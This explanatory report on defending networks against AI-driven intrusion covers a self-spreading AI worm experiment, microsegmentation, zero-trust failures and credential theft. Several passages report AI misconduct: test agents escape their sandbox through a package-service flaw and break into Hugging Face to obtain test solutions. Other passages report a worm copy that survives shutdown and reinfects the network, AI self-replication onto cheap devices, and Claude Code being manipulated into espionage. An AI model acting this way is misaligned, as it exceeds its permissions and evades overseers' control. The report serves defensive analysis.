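The worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70% of the network. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reported nearly three quarters of the network, but the 73.8% given by Guan and colleagues is a share of only the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

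The researchers' counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, which is lower than the reported 44%. The 44% probably leaves out attempts in which the worm misidentified the weakness, since 82% × 44% is about 36%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%, which it describes as poor but high enough to be concerning.

The worm spread despite a low success rate per attempt because other copies tried again when one failed. One Linux server withstood 35 of 44 attempts but was still compromised nine times across the 15 runs. Retrying helped much less against the hardest targets. Only ten of 222 attempts on four web servers succeeded. On the machine with the flaw that WannaCry exploited, the worm succeeded in eight of 30 attempts, so a well-made fixed exploit may still be more reliable against the one flaw it targets.

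In about two thirds of failed exploitation attempts, the worm chose a suitable technique but made mistakes in the attack code, such as wrong punctuation or settings. In another quarter, it identified the type of weakness but could not find the vulnerable component. Guan and colleagues used a small model from 2025 and expect such failures to become rarer as models get better at writing code.

Installing a copy was also too difficult for the model on its own, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools, and the model dealt with problems the tools could not handle. The 88% success rate therefore depends partly on code that people wrote in advance.

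### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained administrator rights on them in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%, compared with 32% on the other 30 machines.

The worm had public information about the new flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them, and one of those two was unusually reliable to exploit. The higher rate therefore does not mean that new flaws are generally easier to exploit. The test shows that the worm can apply published information that was not in its model's training data, but not that it can discover unknown flaws.

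That is still a serious problem for defenders. Real attackers exploited one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure, and a working exploit for another was public before most versions of Linux had a patch. An organisation that takes weeks to test and install updates would be exposed to a worm with access to such information, but it would also be exposed to a skilled human attacker.

### A network without defences

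Every machine in the test had a planted weakness, although a set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs. A real company has machines with no weakness that such a worm could use, and the worm would waste time on them. The researchers also supplied login details for ordinary accounts on at least two machines, so the worm only had to obtain administrator rights there.

The test machines ran no antivirus software, endpoint detection or active firewall. Every machine could also contact every other, which the researchers call a worst case. Their figures therefore measure how well the worm attacks unprotected, vulnerable machines. They don't show how many machines it would reach in a defended company.

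The worm was also easy to notice. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help it hide, and it contacted other machines over unusual network ports, automatically installed new login keys and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Each run included about 44 failed attempts to take over a machine. Endpoint detection would have had many chances to raise an alarm, and one early alarm could have led defenders to isolate the first infected machines.

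A worm designed for real use might not show these signs. Guan and colleagues warn that the same model could help delete logs or imitate normal traffic. Only a test with endpoint detection running could show whether that defence would have stopped the worm.

### The shared pool of processors

The evidence that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power is also weaker than the evidence for the spread figures. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, too few to give every simulated network its own, so in the main runs all copies of the worm used a language model on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. Each copy sent its requests back through the chain of earlier copies to the first attacker machine, which forwarded them to the pool.

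In these runs, disconnecting the attacker machine would have cut every copy of the worm off from the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that no single point of control could halt the worm, because it is designed to run its own model on each captured GPU machine, but the main runs did not test this.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator rights on GPU machines and asked it to install and run both the model and a copy of itself there. It succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. In the main runs, the worm took over an average of 3.7 GPU machines, so at that rate two or three of them would have hosted the model. The complete process is therefore plausible, but a real worm would start with less computing power, and the researchers acknowledge that their spreading times may be optimistic.

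The worm also needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory to run its model. Chips of this class cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each. Millions are in use, mostly in data centres, but many offices have none. In those offices, the worm would have to connect to a GPU machine elsewhere, and a firewall could block that connection.

Even with the shared pool, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. On average, a new copy started every eight hours across the network. A policy engine that received an alert within four hours of an infection, as in the earlier example, could often cut off the infected machine before the worm spread from it. This advantage depends on detecting the infection and will shrink as models become faster.

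### One run with the administrators' passwords

In a run they excluded from their results, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of management passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and reinfected the network.

This happened in a single accidental run, but it suggests that an organisation removing a worm also has to change any passwords the worm may have collected, or one surviving copy can reinfect the cleaned machines. It also suggests that a login that works on every machine can let a worm into machines that have been patched. The main runs had a milder form of this problem, because the planted route into five machines was a password that also worked elsewhere.

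### The countermeasures that the researchers propose

Guan and colleagues propose several defences against worms of this kind, but they tested none of them:

- monitoring networks for the behaviour that the worm showed in the experiment
- using AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and automating the checks that delay patches
- removing unnecessary software, so that each machine has fewer possible flaws
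- adopting a zero-trust architecture
- dividing the network by microsegmentation, so that each infected machine can reach fewer others.

Zero trust would probably have blocked some of the worm's routes through the test network. Several machines offered services that required no login. A policy enforcement point in front of those services would have refused requests from unapproved users or devices, so such requests could not have reached the flaws behind it. A second login factor would have made the reused passwords less useful to the worm.

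Other routes might have remained open, since a worm on an employee's laptop could still attack a flaw in any web application the employee is allowed to use. Zero trust reduces the number of machines the worm can attack from any one place, but it does not fix the flaws in those machines.

Microsegmentation does not depend on recognising the worm or predicting which flaw it will use. How much it would have helped depends on which connections the company still had to allow, and the experiment provides no data on that.

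### Replies and later experiments

The published responses differ mainly in how much weight they give to the missing defences. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that some experts see no reason to panic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It adds that segmenting networks, cancelling credentials, isolating infected machines and patching still break the worm's routes. It cites the study by Guan and colleagues for this claim, so it does not provide independent evidence that these measures work.

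Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, give a reason to doubt that such a worm could soon cause another WannaCry. They argue that the main obstacle to a worldwide worm is developing an "elite" exploit, one that takes control of widely used software without any action by the user. Guan and colleagues' worm did not need one because its targets had many weaknesses that were easier to exploit. The two positions are compatible if AI-driven worms first become a threat inside poorly maintained networks. But Halstead and Righetti note that AI models became much better at developing exploits in 2026, and that their own survey's forecasts now look conservative.

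As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with defences switched on. Guan and colleagues intend to release their test network, which would let others compare results with and without defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on networks that also lacked active defenders and defensive tools. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it plans tests with endpoint detection and real-time response.

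One possible defence is to mislead the attacker's language model. The 2026 survey *LLM agents security duality* describes a 2024 framework by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues that disrupted autonomous AI attackers in 90% of tests. Decoy systems deceived them 95% of the time. The survey calls this field preliminary, and the results come from attackers other than the worm, which may have been easier to fool than the worm would be.

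Research on attacks has moved faster. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study from October, examined whether a worm could do without expensive GPUs. In tests aimed at cheap connected devices, such as television boxes, a small model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of this size could complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, though these simplified tests left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

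Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Such a worm might take days to double in number, but defenders would have no central system to shut down. Many connected devices cannot run endpoint detection or a zero-trust agent, so their protection would depend largely on what the surrounding network allows them to reach.

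## How much network segmentation limits an intruder

The worm experiment used a flat network, in which every machine could contact every other. Microsegmentation divides a network into very small zones, with explicit rules for every connection between them, and removes the connections that an organisation's work does not need. The older approach, macrosegmentation, uses a few large zones, such as one for office computers and one for all the servers in a data centre, so an intruder who takes over one server can often contact the rest.

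*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains how to adopt microsegmentation and describes three anonymous organisations that did so, but it does not measure how well the methods contain intruders. Evidence on that comes from a few small or model-based studies and from tests in which professionals broke into real networks.

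### Where the rules take effect

Suppose staff open personnel records through a web page. Their laptops contact a web server, the web server contacts an application server, and the application server contacts the database. The organisation allows these three kinds of connection and refuses all others, including connections from a laptop straight to the database or to another laptop. It can enforce these rules in several places:

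| Place | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Routers and firewalls filter the traffic that passes through them | Reuses existing equipment and protects devices that cannot run extra software | Gives little information about the program or person behind a connection |
| Virtual machine host | The hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer, filters each machine's traffic | Works with many existing virtual machines | Rules may not transfer to another maker's hypervisor |
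| Host agent | A program on each laptop or server filters that computer's connections | Works wherever the laptop is and can take the user and program into account | Needs installation and upkeep on every computer |

Cloud services have similar tools, as do containers, which are packaged applications that share an operating system. CISA expects most organisations to combine several methods.

Where an organisation enforces segmentation rules affects what malware can bypass. A firewall can filter only the traffic that passes through it. Many organisations divide their networks into virtual local area networks (VLANs), but Gambo and Almulhem (2026) point out in *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* that these do not control traffic between devices in the same VLAN. A host agent can control that traffic, but malware with administrator rights may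 be able to switch the agent off. A hypervisor or firewall applies its rules outside the infected machine, where the malware cannot easily change them.

### Learning which connections to allow

Few organisations have a complete list of the connections their applications need. CISA recommends working on one application or group of systems at a time. The team records the traffic to and from it, asks the people who use and run it whether the list is complete, and drafts the rules. The team first applies the rules in a permissive mode, which reports violations but does not block them. Once the reports no longer reveal forgotten connections, it starts blocking violations.

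Segmentation rules based on recorded traffic can be wrong in two ways. A month of records will not include a connection that the accounts department uses only at the end of the year, so the new rules would block it. If malware is already active, its connections may be listed as normal. This resembles poisoning, although the attacker need not have intended it.

Software can also propose the rules. Gambo and Almulhem designed a system for industrial devices that learns to compress traffic records and reconstruct them. It groups devices and traffic that behave alike into segments, then calculates a risk score from how badly it reconstructs a record and how far the record lies from the others. It allows or blocks the traffic based on this score. On one industrial dataset, the best version separated harmless and malicious traffic almost perfectly. However, the researchers assume an attacker cannot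 tamper with the training or with the devices that enforce the rules.

### Two real networks, flat and segmented

Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, used data from a university and a care organisation to calculate the effects of microsegmentation. They compared the network as segmented by its firewall rules with a flat version in which every machine could contact every other. One of the four researchers works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

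| Measure | University (300 machines) | Care organisation (238 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections allowed, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Direct connections allowed, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Average steps between connected machines, segmented | 2.14 | 2.17 |
| Most steps needed, segmented | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs of machines with no route between them, segmented | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Microsegmentation removed about 95% of the direct connections in both networks, so the average machine could contact about 13 others instead of all of them. But an intruder who takes over one machine can use it to reach others. If every permitted connection could be exploited, an intruder at the university could still get from one machine to another in 94.4% of cases.

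The main reason is that some servers have to communicate with almost everything. They include the servers that manage accounts, make backups and translate network names into addresses. The university had more of these services than the care organisation, which explains why so few of its machines were out of reach. An organisation with limited time should therefore secure these servers first.

The 95% figure is more relevant to malware that defenders catch soon after its first move, while the 5.6% and 27.3% figures are more relevant to an intruder who has weeks to work through the network.

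Basta and colleagues also combined the university's firewall rules with a scan for software flaws to map the possible attacks. Segmentation cut the number of shortest attack routes from about 1.6 million to 3,455, but the easiest routes still took only two steps. The modelled risk of compromise fell by an average of 20%. For one machine examined in detail, it fell from 0.80 to 0.64, because segmentation made the machine's four known flaws harder to reach but did not remove them.

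The researchers' summary figure, an improvement of 60% to 90%, refers to counts of connections and routes. The 20% figure is more relevant to a defender, but it depends on standard severity scores for the flaws, and nobody attacked either network. The flat network is also a worst case, since it assumes that every machine accepts connections on every port. An organisation that already has a few large zones would gain less.

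### Repeated attempts and missing connections

A simple calculation shows why removing a connection is better than making it harder to exploit. In the worm experiment, Guan and colleagues reported that 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. If each attempt has this chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.44)⁵ = 1 − 0.56⁵ ≈ 94.5%.

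The table applies this to an infected laptop and the personnel database. In the flat network, the malware has to take over only the database server. In the segmented one, it has to take over the web server, the application server and the database server in turn, so the chances of success at each step are multiplied together.

| Route to the database | One attempt per machine | Up to five attempts per machine |
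|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | 44% | 94.5% |
| Through the web and application servers | 8.5% | 84% |
| No permitted route | 0% | 0% |

The longer route protects well against a single attempt, but most of that protection disappears if the malware can retry. It still slows the malware, which may need 15 attempts instead of five, and each failure gives defenders another chance to notice. A blocked connection stays blocked however many times the malware tries, provided that the rule is correct and the device enforcing it has not been compromised.

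Real attempts are not independent, partly because some machines are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time on half the machines and 8% of the time on the other half. The average is still 44%, but five attempts on each machine would take over only 67% of them, because most of the harder machines would not be compromised.

A worm's repeated attempts to enter a machine are also linked because they can depend on the same login details. Guan and colleagues found that attacks using login details depended on whether the worm had already collected the right ones, usually from another machine. Without them, trying again does not improve the worm's chances.

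### NetZone and permissions for each process

Most segmentation rules treat a computer as a single unit, so malware on an administrator's laptop can use the administrator's connections. NetZone, a research system from August 2026, is designed to give each process, or running program, its own permissions. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026) explains the need for this with an example. Alice, an administrator, is allowed to use a sensitive server, but Bob is not. If Bob breaks into Alice's computer and connects to the server from there, an ordinary firewall allows it because the connection comes from her machine.

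NetZone handles the same attack as follows:

1. When Bob logs in, a central controller turns the administrators' rules into a list of permissions. For each machine in a part of the network, the list contains a 1 if Bob may contact it and a 0 if not.
2. Small programs in the operating system attach this list to Bob's processes. Any process that they start receives the same list.
3. When Bob connects to Alice's computer, the list travels with the first packets of data. The process that receives the connection takes on Bob's permissions, not Alice's.
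4. When that process tries to contact the server, a network switch looks up the server in the list, finds a 0 and drops the connection. Alice's own programs can still connect.

A cryptographic check lets the switch reject any list that someone has altered on the way.

The researchers tested NetZone on three virtual machines, one each for Alice, Bob and the server. Of the seven attacks they ran, one exploited a software flaw, one used a program that imitates self-spreading malware, and five tried to steal data through different channels. All seven reached the server when only a traditional firewall protected it, but none did with NetZone switched on, and legitimate traffic still kept 99.9% of its speed.

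The experiment is a useful check that the mechanism works, but it is little evidence of how NetZone would do against real intruders. All seven attacks went from Bob through Alice to the server, and the same missing permission stopped them all, so the experiment is closer to one test with seven tools than to seven separate tests. Even if the attacks had been independent, blocking all seven would not rule out a failure rate of 35% by the usual statistical standard. The researchers also wrote rules to fit the scenario, while a real organisation has to write them without knowing which route an intruder will take.

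Bajaber and colleagues also tested three larger layouts: a social media service, a video streaming service and an emulation of Stanford University's main network. A script tried every route from a compromised machine to a target. Firewalls blocked 3% to 5% of the routes, while NetZone blocked them all. But the firewall rules mainly stopped direct connections, so the result does not show how NetZone compares with strict microsegmentation. The attacker also never obtained the identity of a user who was allowed to reach the target.

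NetZone is not designed to stop someone who uses stolen login details. It also assumes that its rules are correct and that the attacker does not control the core of the operating system. It can tell Bob's activity from Alice's because Bob arrives over the network with a different list of permissions, but it seems unable to tell Alice's activity from that of malware she launches. If she opens an infected attachment, the malware starts as one of her processes and would inherit her permissions.

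The measured slowdown is small. The switch adds between 110 and 160 billionths of a second to ordinary packets. The first packet of a connection into another part of the network can take about 110 millionths of a second longer. On each computer, the extra programs add 2 to 7 millionths of a second to the operations they monitor (3 to 9 in the paper's introduction). Starting a new program normally takes 432 millionths of a second, so the added delay is about 1%. One switch can support around 16,000 users and 200,000 simultaneous connections.

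Installation would probably be the greater obstacle for most organisations. NetZone needs programmable switches throughout the network and extra software on every computer, and the researchers tested that software only on Linux.

### What intruders achieved in real organisations

Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission, show how segmentation works in practice. CISA (2023) describes an exercise at a large critical infrastructure operator with mature security, where the red team gained lasting access and moved between several geographically separate sites. CISA (2024) describes another in which the team took over a server that controls logins for the whole network and a dashboard for industrial equipment. The team got in through a remote-control page left over from another company's earlier security test, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024).

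An inspection by CISA and the US Coast Guard found similar weaknesses without simulating an attack. Office computers and industrial systems were insufficiently segmented, and many workstations shared administrator passwords (CISA, 2025). AFCEA adds that ordinary user accounts could connect from office computers directly to the network that controls equipment.

These cases show that large organisations can leave important routes open, but they do not measure how much segmentation reduces the damage, because nobody repeated the attacks on a better-segmented version of the same network. Basta and colleagues found only one earlier attempt to measure the overall effect of microsegmentation, and it used a simulated network.

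TechIntelPro's *Zero Networks Powers CISA's Zero Trust Microsegmentation*, an article promoting a microsegmentation vendor's products, cites a survey in which 96% of 145 IT professionals called microsegmentation critical. The survey measured opinion, so it does not show how well microsegmentation contains an intruder.

### Missed intrusions multiplied by reach

A second calculation combines segmentation with detection. Suppose an organisation suffers 100 intrusions, and those that the detector catches spread no further. The expected number of machines that the intruders reach is

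intrusions × share missed × machines reached per missed intrusion.

| Share of intrusions missed | Flat network, 20 machines each | Segmented network, 3 machines each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 |
| 62% | 1,240 | 186 |

The two miss rates are close to REPLICANT's success rates against Android detectors trained on REPLICANT itself and on a simpler attack. The reach of 20 machines is about the worm's average in its flat test network, and the reach of three is invented for the example. Segmentation lowers the total by 85% in both rows because detection and reach are unrelated in the formula.

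The intrusions that a detector misses may be the ones that reach the most machines. Suppose 95 of the 100 intrusions start on ordinary computers and reach two machines each, while five start on management servers and reach 22 each. The average is still three. If the detector misses ten intrusions at random, the expected total is still 30 machines. If the ten include all five that start on management servers, the total is 5 × 22 + 5 × 2 = 120 machines.

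This is plausible because administrators routinely contact many machines from management servers, so an intruder who does the same may not stand out. The two failures also both depend on the attacker's skill. In a red-team exercise at a US federal agency, CISA found that looking for known malicious techniques made it harder to detect others. An attacker who can avoid familiar techniques is probably also better at finding permitted routes through the network.

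Several layers of detection can fail together too. In the 2023 exercise, the organisation had intrusion detection, endpoint protection, web traffic logs and Windows logs, but did not detect the red team's lateral movement with any of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening*. If each layer had independently missed 20% of such activity, all four would have missed it only 0.16% of the time. The failures probably had common causes, such as techniques that looked like ordinary administration.

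Segmentation can also help detection. When malware tries a forbidden connection, the blocked attempt can raise an alert even if the malware scanner missed it. A segmented network blocks more of these attempts than a flat one, especially when malware explores at random.

### Permitted routes, broad rules and old equipment

Segmentation has to leave open the connections people need for their work, such as those from staff laptops to the web server in the personnel example. Smaller segments leave an intruder fewer routes but require more decisions. Ten segments have 90 possible directions of traffic between them, and 100 segments have 9,900. Most can stay closed by default, but someone has to identify the exceptions and update them whenever an application changes. CISA notes that larger segments are easier to manage but may need extra monitoring because movement inside them is freer. A team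 under pressure to end an outage may allow all office computers to contact all servers, which undoes much of the segmentation if nobody later removes the rule.

Older equipment is a particular problem in factories, power stations and waterworks. A 2026 guide by CISA and four other US government bodies, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, warns that segmentation alone is "not foolproof". Someone can connect networks that were meant to be physically separate, set up a VLAN incorrectly or write rules that are too permissive. Scanning the network to list old controllers can knock some of them offline. A wrongly blocked connection could interrupt a physical process, so operators need a tested way to override the rules in an emergency.

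An organisation can place a firewall around a group of devices that cannot run a host agent. If a device only reports measurements, a data diode is a stricter option. This hardware lets data travel in only one direction, so the device can send readings out but nobody can send commands back through the same link. Malware could still arrive on a USB stick, so the guide also recommends controls on removable media.

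### Learned detectors inside the segments

Segmentation leaves permitted connections open, so some researchers add machine-learning detectors that look for unusual traffic within and between segments. Joseph (2025), in *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics*, simulated a company network with five segments and 250,000 traffic records. Including each record's segment in the detectors' input raised one model's F1 score from 0.90 to 0.94 and another's from 0.92 to 0.95. This probably helps because a large transfer may be normal for a web server but suspicious for a database.

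The test provides little evidence about containment because the simulation let all traffic through while collecting the data. About 15% of the traffic was malicious, far more than most companies would see, so a larger share of alarms would be false in normal use. The results also don't cover attackers who changed tactics to fool the detectors.

Such attacks are realistic. In the tests on network intrusion detectors described earlier, evasion attacks still succeeded 25% of the time on average after adversarial training. Gambo and Almulhem also assume that an intruder can make a compromised device imitate normal traffic. An intruder who fools the detector can use permitted connections without raising an alarm, but the segmentation rules still block all others.

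Joseph also proposes cutting off a segment automatically after an alarm. However, adding segment information raised the false positive rate by up to 2% in segments with little traffic. Such a segment may contain a backup server or an industrial controller, and cutting it off by mistake could do more harm than waiting briefly for someone to check the alarm.

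## When credentials or the zero-trust system itself are compromised

A policy engine refuses requests that break its rules. It gives much less protection when an intruder holds valid credentials, or when a flaw in the system makes it accept false ones. NIST anticipated both problems in 2020, when it listed seven threats to a zero-trust network:

1. An attacker or a careless administrator changes the settings of the policy engine or policy administrator.
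2. An attacker overloads or cuts off these components, so nobody can open anything.
3. An attacker uses stolen credentials, or an employee misuses valid ones.
4. Monitoring tools cannot read encrypted traffic.
5. An attacker steals stored information about the network, such as its access rules.
6. The organisation depends on one supplier's proprietary technology and cannot easily replace it after a security failure.
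7. Software that helps run the system makes mistakes, or an attacker tricks it into misusing its privileges.

Tampering with the policy engine would do a lot of damage because it is what SecurityWeek describes as the brain of the design. To counter this, NIST recommends logging and auditing every change to the engine's configuration. That helps against tampering but not against a mistake in the supplier's code, because such a mistake may not change the customer's settings.

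### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, a chatbot sold by Salesloft, connects to its customers' other software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. These connections use OAuth tokens, which let one program open data in another without a password, and an ordinary token works for anyone who presents it.

Hackers stole Drift's tokens and used them to access Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports more than 700 affected organisations.

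The tokens were genuine, so checking their validity did not help, and the victims did not check whether Drift was the one using them. A second login factor made no difference either, because a token bypasses that step and can outlast an ordinary session, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains.

Okta, which sells identity software, was also a Drift customer, and hackers tried to use one of the stolen tokens to access its Salesforce records. The attempts failed because Okta accepted the token only from a fixed range of network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. However, the restriction might not have stopped requests sent through Drift's own servers, and the hackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment.

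Few companies had taken the same precaution. CyberScoop reports that setting address limits is often laborious manual work that needs help from every supplier involved, and Okta adds that many online services do not offer the option.

Narrow permissions also limited the damage. The hackers used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could not open other accounts at the same companies because those accounts were not connected to Drift.

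Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. Revoking the tokens did not disable the passwords and keys in the exported data, so Larsen and colleagues advised customers to find and replace those too. The hackers had deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could check what the hackers had taken.

The original break-in happened much earlier. According to SecurityWeek, investigators found that the intruder had used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into that account or why the tokens were in Drift's cloud environment.

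Revoking one supplier's tokens did not fix the general weakness. From late October, hackers used tokens stolen from another supplier, Gainsight, in the same way. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and says its controls again prevented a breach.

### A flaw in the identity provider: Microsoft Entra ID

An identity provider is a service that confirms who a user is. Microsoft's is Entra ID (formerly Azure AD), which was the policy engine in NIST's build E3B1. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could have become an administrator of almost any organisation that used Entra ID, as he describes in *One Token to rule them all* (2025).

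Microsoft's internal services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. An old interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from, so a token from Mollema's test organisation worked in others. *Archived source #246*, an entry in a database of cloud flaws, adds that the flaw bypassed Conditional Access, the feature customers use to set their own access rules, so even well-written rules would have given no protection.

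Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July. Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days and added further safeguards on 6 August, according to The Stack. Applications can no longer request Actor tokens for the old interface. BornCity's *Vulnerability CVE-2025-55241 in Entra ID enabled global admin takeover in tenants* notes that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and that the details became public on 17 September, two months after the fix.

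ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw could've allowed hackers to compromise* reports no sign that attackers exploited the flaw. This is limited reassurance, because SecurityWeek says an intruder could have got in without leaving a trace. The database entry does recommend reviewing audit logs, so some account changes might have shown up there. An intruder who only read information would probably have been harder to find.

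The central design also made the repair fast. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft could protect all of them at once.

### Flaws in zero-trust access products

Many companies buy zero-trust network access (ZTNA) products to replace the virtual private networks (VPNs) that staff used to connect through from home. A VPN often gives users access to a large part of the network, while a ZTNA product acts as a policy enforcement point and connects each user only to approved applications.

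The British security company AmberWolf spent seven months examining products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. It presented the results in August 2025 at the hacker conference DEF CON. The abstract of the talk, DEF CON's *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (2025), argues that such products inherit weaknesses from VPNs and add new ones through their cloud services. NetFoundry's *Lessons from DEF CON 33* and CISO2CISO describe the main flaws:

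| Supplier | What failed |
|---|---|
| Zscaler | The product did not properly check the digital signature on messages confirming a user's login |
| Netskope | An attacker could bypass the login check during enrolment, or impersonate another customer's users with a key that could not be revoked |
| Check Point | Encryption keys built into the product exposed customer data in diagnostic logs |

Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* considers the flaws significant but calls the phrase "total bust" overblown. That seems right, because the products failed to make a check that zero trust requires. Still, a company whose gateway admits unauthorised users is exposed either way. Applications that relied on the gateway alone would have had no protection, though a separate login would still have provided some.

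Fixes can also take a long time to reach customers. NetFoundry, which sells a competing product, says many organisations using Netskope were still exposed 16 months after disclosure.

### Harvested credentials in the 2025 espionage campaign

AI agents can use stolen credentials too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into carrying out intrusions. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into some of them.

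Once inside, the agents harvested login details and used them to get further into the victims' systems. A policy engine that checked only the account would have treated them as a user with valid permissions. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts and added ways to flag similar activity. This stopped this use of Claude but could not cancel the credentials the attackers had already collected. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell which of their controls failed or why the attacks on other targets did not succeed.

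### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Much more is known about an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, according to its technical report on the incident (2026). The agents concluded that Hugging Face might have the test solutions and broke in to get them.

OpenAI's test environment blocked direct internet access, and the block worked when an agent tried to connect. But the agents were allowed to use an internal software package service that could reach the internet, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it. They then found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset, and used exposed tokens and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to enter its production systems.

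The permissions attached to each stolen credential largely determined what happened next. The table combines OpenAI's report with the summary of Hugging Face's timeline in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A cluster here is a group of servers managed together.

| Credential or boundary | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared account for managing clusters | Failed: a setup error had given it administrator rights on several clusters |
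| Key for signing identity tokens | Failed: the agents read it and issued valid tokens of their own |
| VPN key left on a compromised machine | Failed: it opened an internal network with 181 devices |
| Temporary credentials of one server | Held: they let an agent read information about that server, but requests for wider access failed |
| Software release process | Held: the agents could change source code, but none of their changes reached a release |

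The shared account caused the most damage. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The temporary server credentials came from the same kind of machine and were just as genuine, but they gave almost no further access because their permissions were narrow.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. According to Hugging Face's summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test.

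Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment and now runs high-risk workloads in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls.

A second episode, on OpenAI's own network, shows why replacing credentials matters. On 19 July, agents in a different test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token. They needed no hidden program on the server, so removing their access would have required replacing the signing key rather than searching for malware.

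### Does zero trust put too much trust in a few components?

Critics object that zero trust moves trust instead of removing it. A company no longer trusts its internal network, but it has to trust its identity provider, policy engine, access gateway and signing keys. The Entra ID flaw is good evidence for this objection, since a single missing check could have let an attacker override the rules of nearly every customer.

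An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose a company has 200 applications. If each has its own login system with a 5% chance of compromise in a year, intruders get into an average of

200 × 0.05 = 10 applications a year.

If one well-protected identity provider controls all 200 and has a 1% chance of compromise, the average falls to

200 × 0.01 = 2 applications a year.

The central system is five times better on average. But the company has a 1% chance of losing all 200 applications at once, which would be practically impossible if the separate systems failed independently. A flaw at a large provider can also hit thousands of companies in the same week, leaving them to compete for the same outside help.

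Older networks also had a central point of failure. In CISA's 2024 exercise, the red team took over a server that controlled logins for the whole network. Abandoning zero trust would therefore not remove this weakness, and it would bring back the broad internal access that zero trust restricts. It is more useful to consider how to limit the damage when a central component fails.

To make stolen credentials harder to use, Okta recommends binding each token to the program that requested it. In one such method, the program signs its requests with a secret key and the receiving service checks the signature, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key.

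Short token lifetimes also help. A token stolen at a random moment remains valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day one. However, many services also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. The Drift hackers stole refresh tokens too, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have kept them out for long.

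Neither measure works if the attacker steals the signing key, as happened at Hugging Face, because the attacker can then issue new tokens whenever the old ones expire. Both also depend on the receiving service performing its checks correctly, which the old Entra ID interface failed to do.

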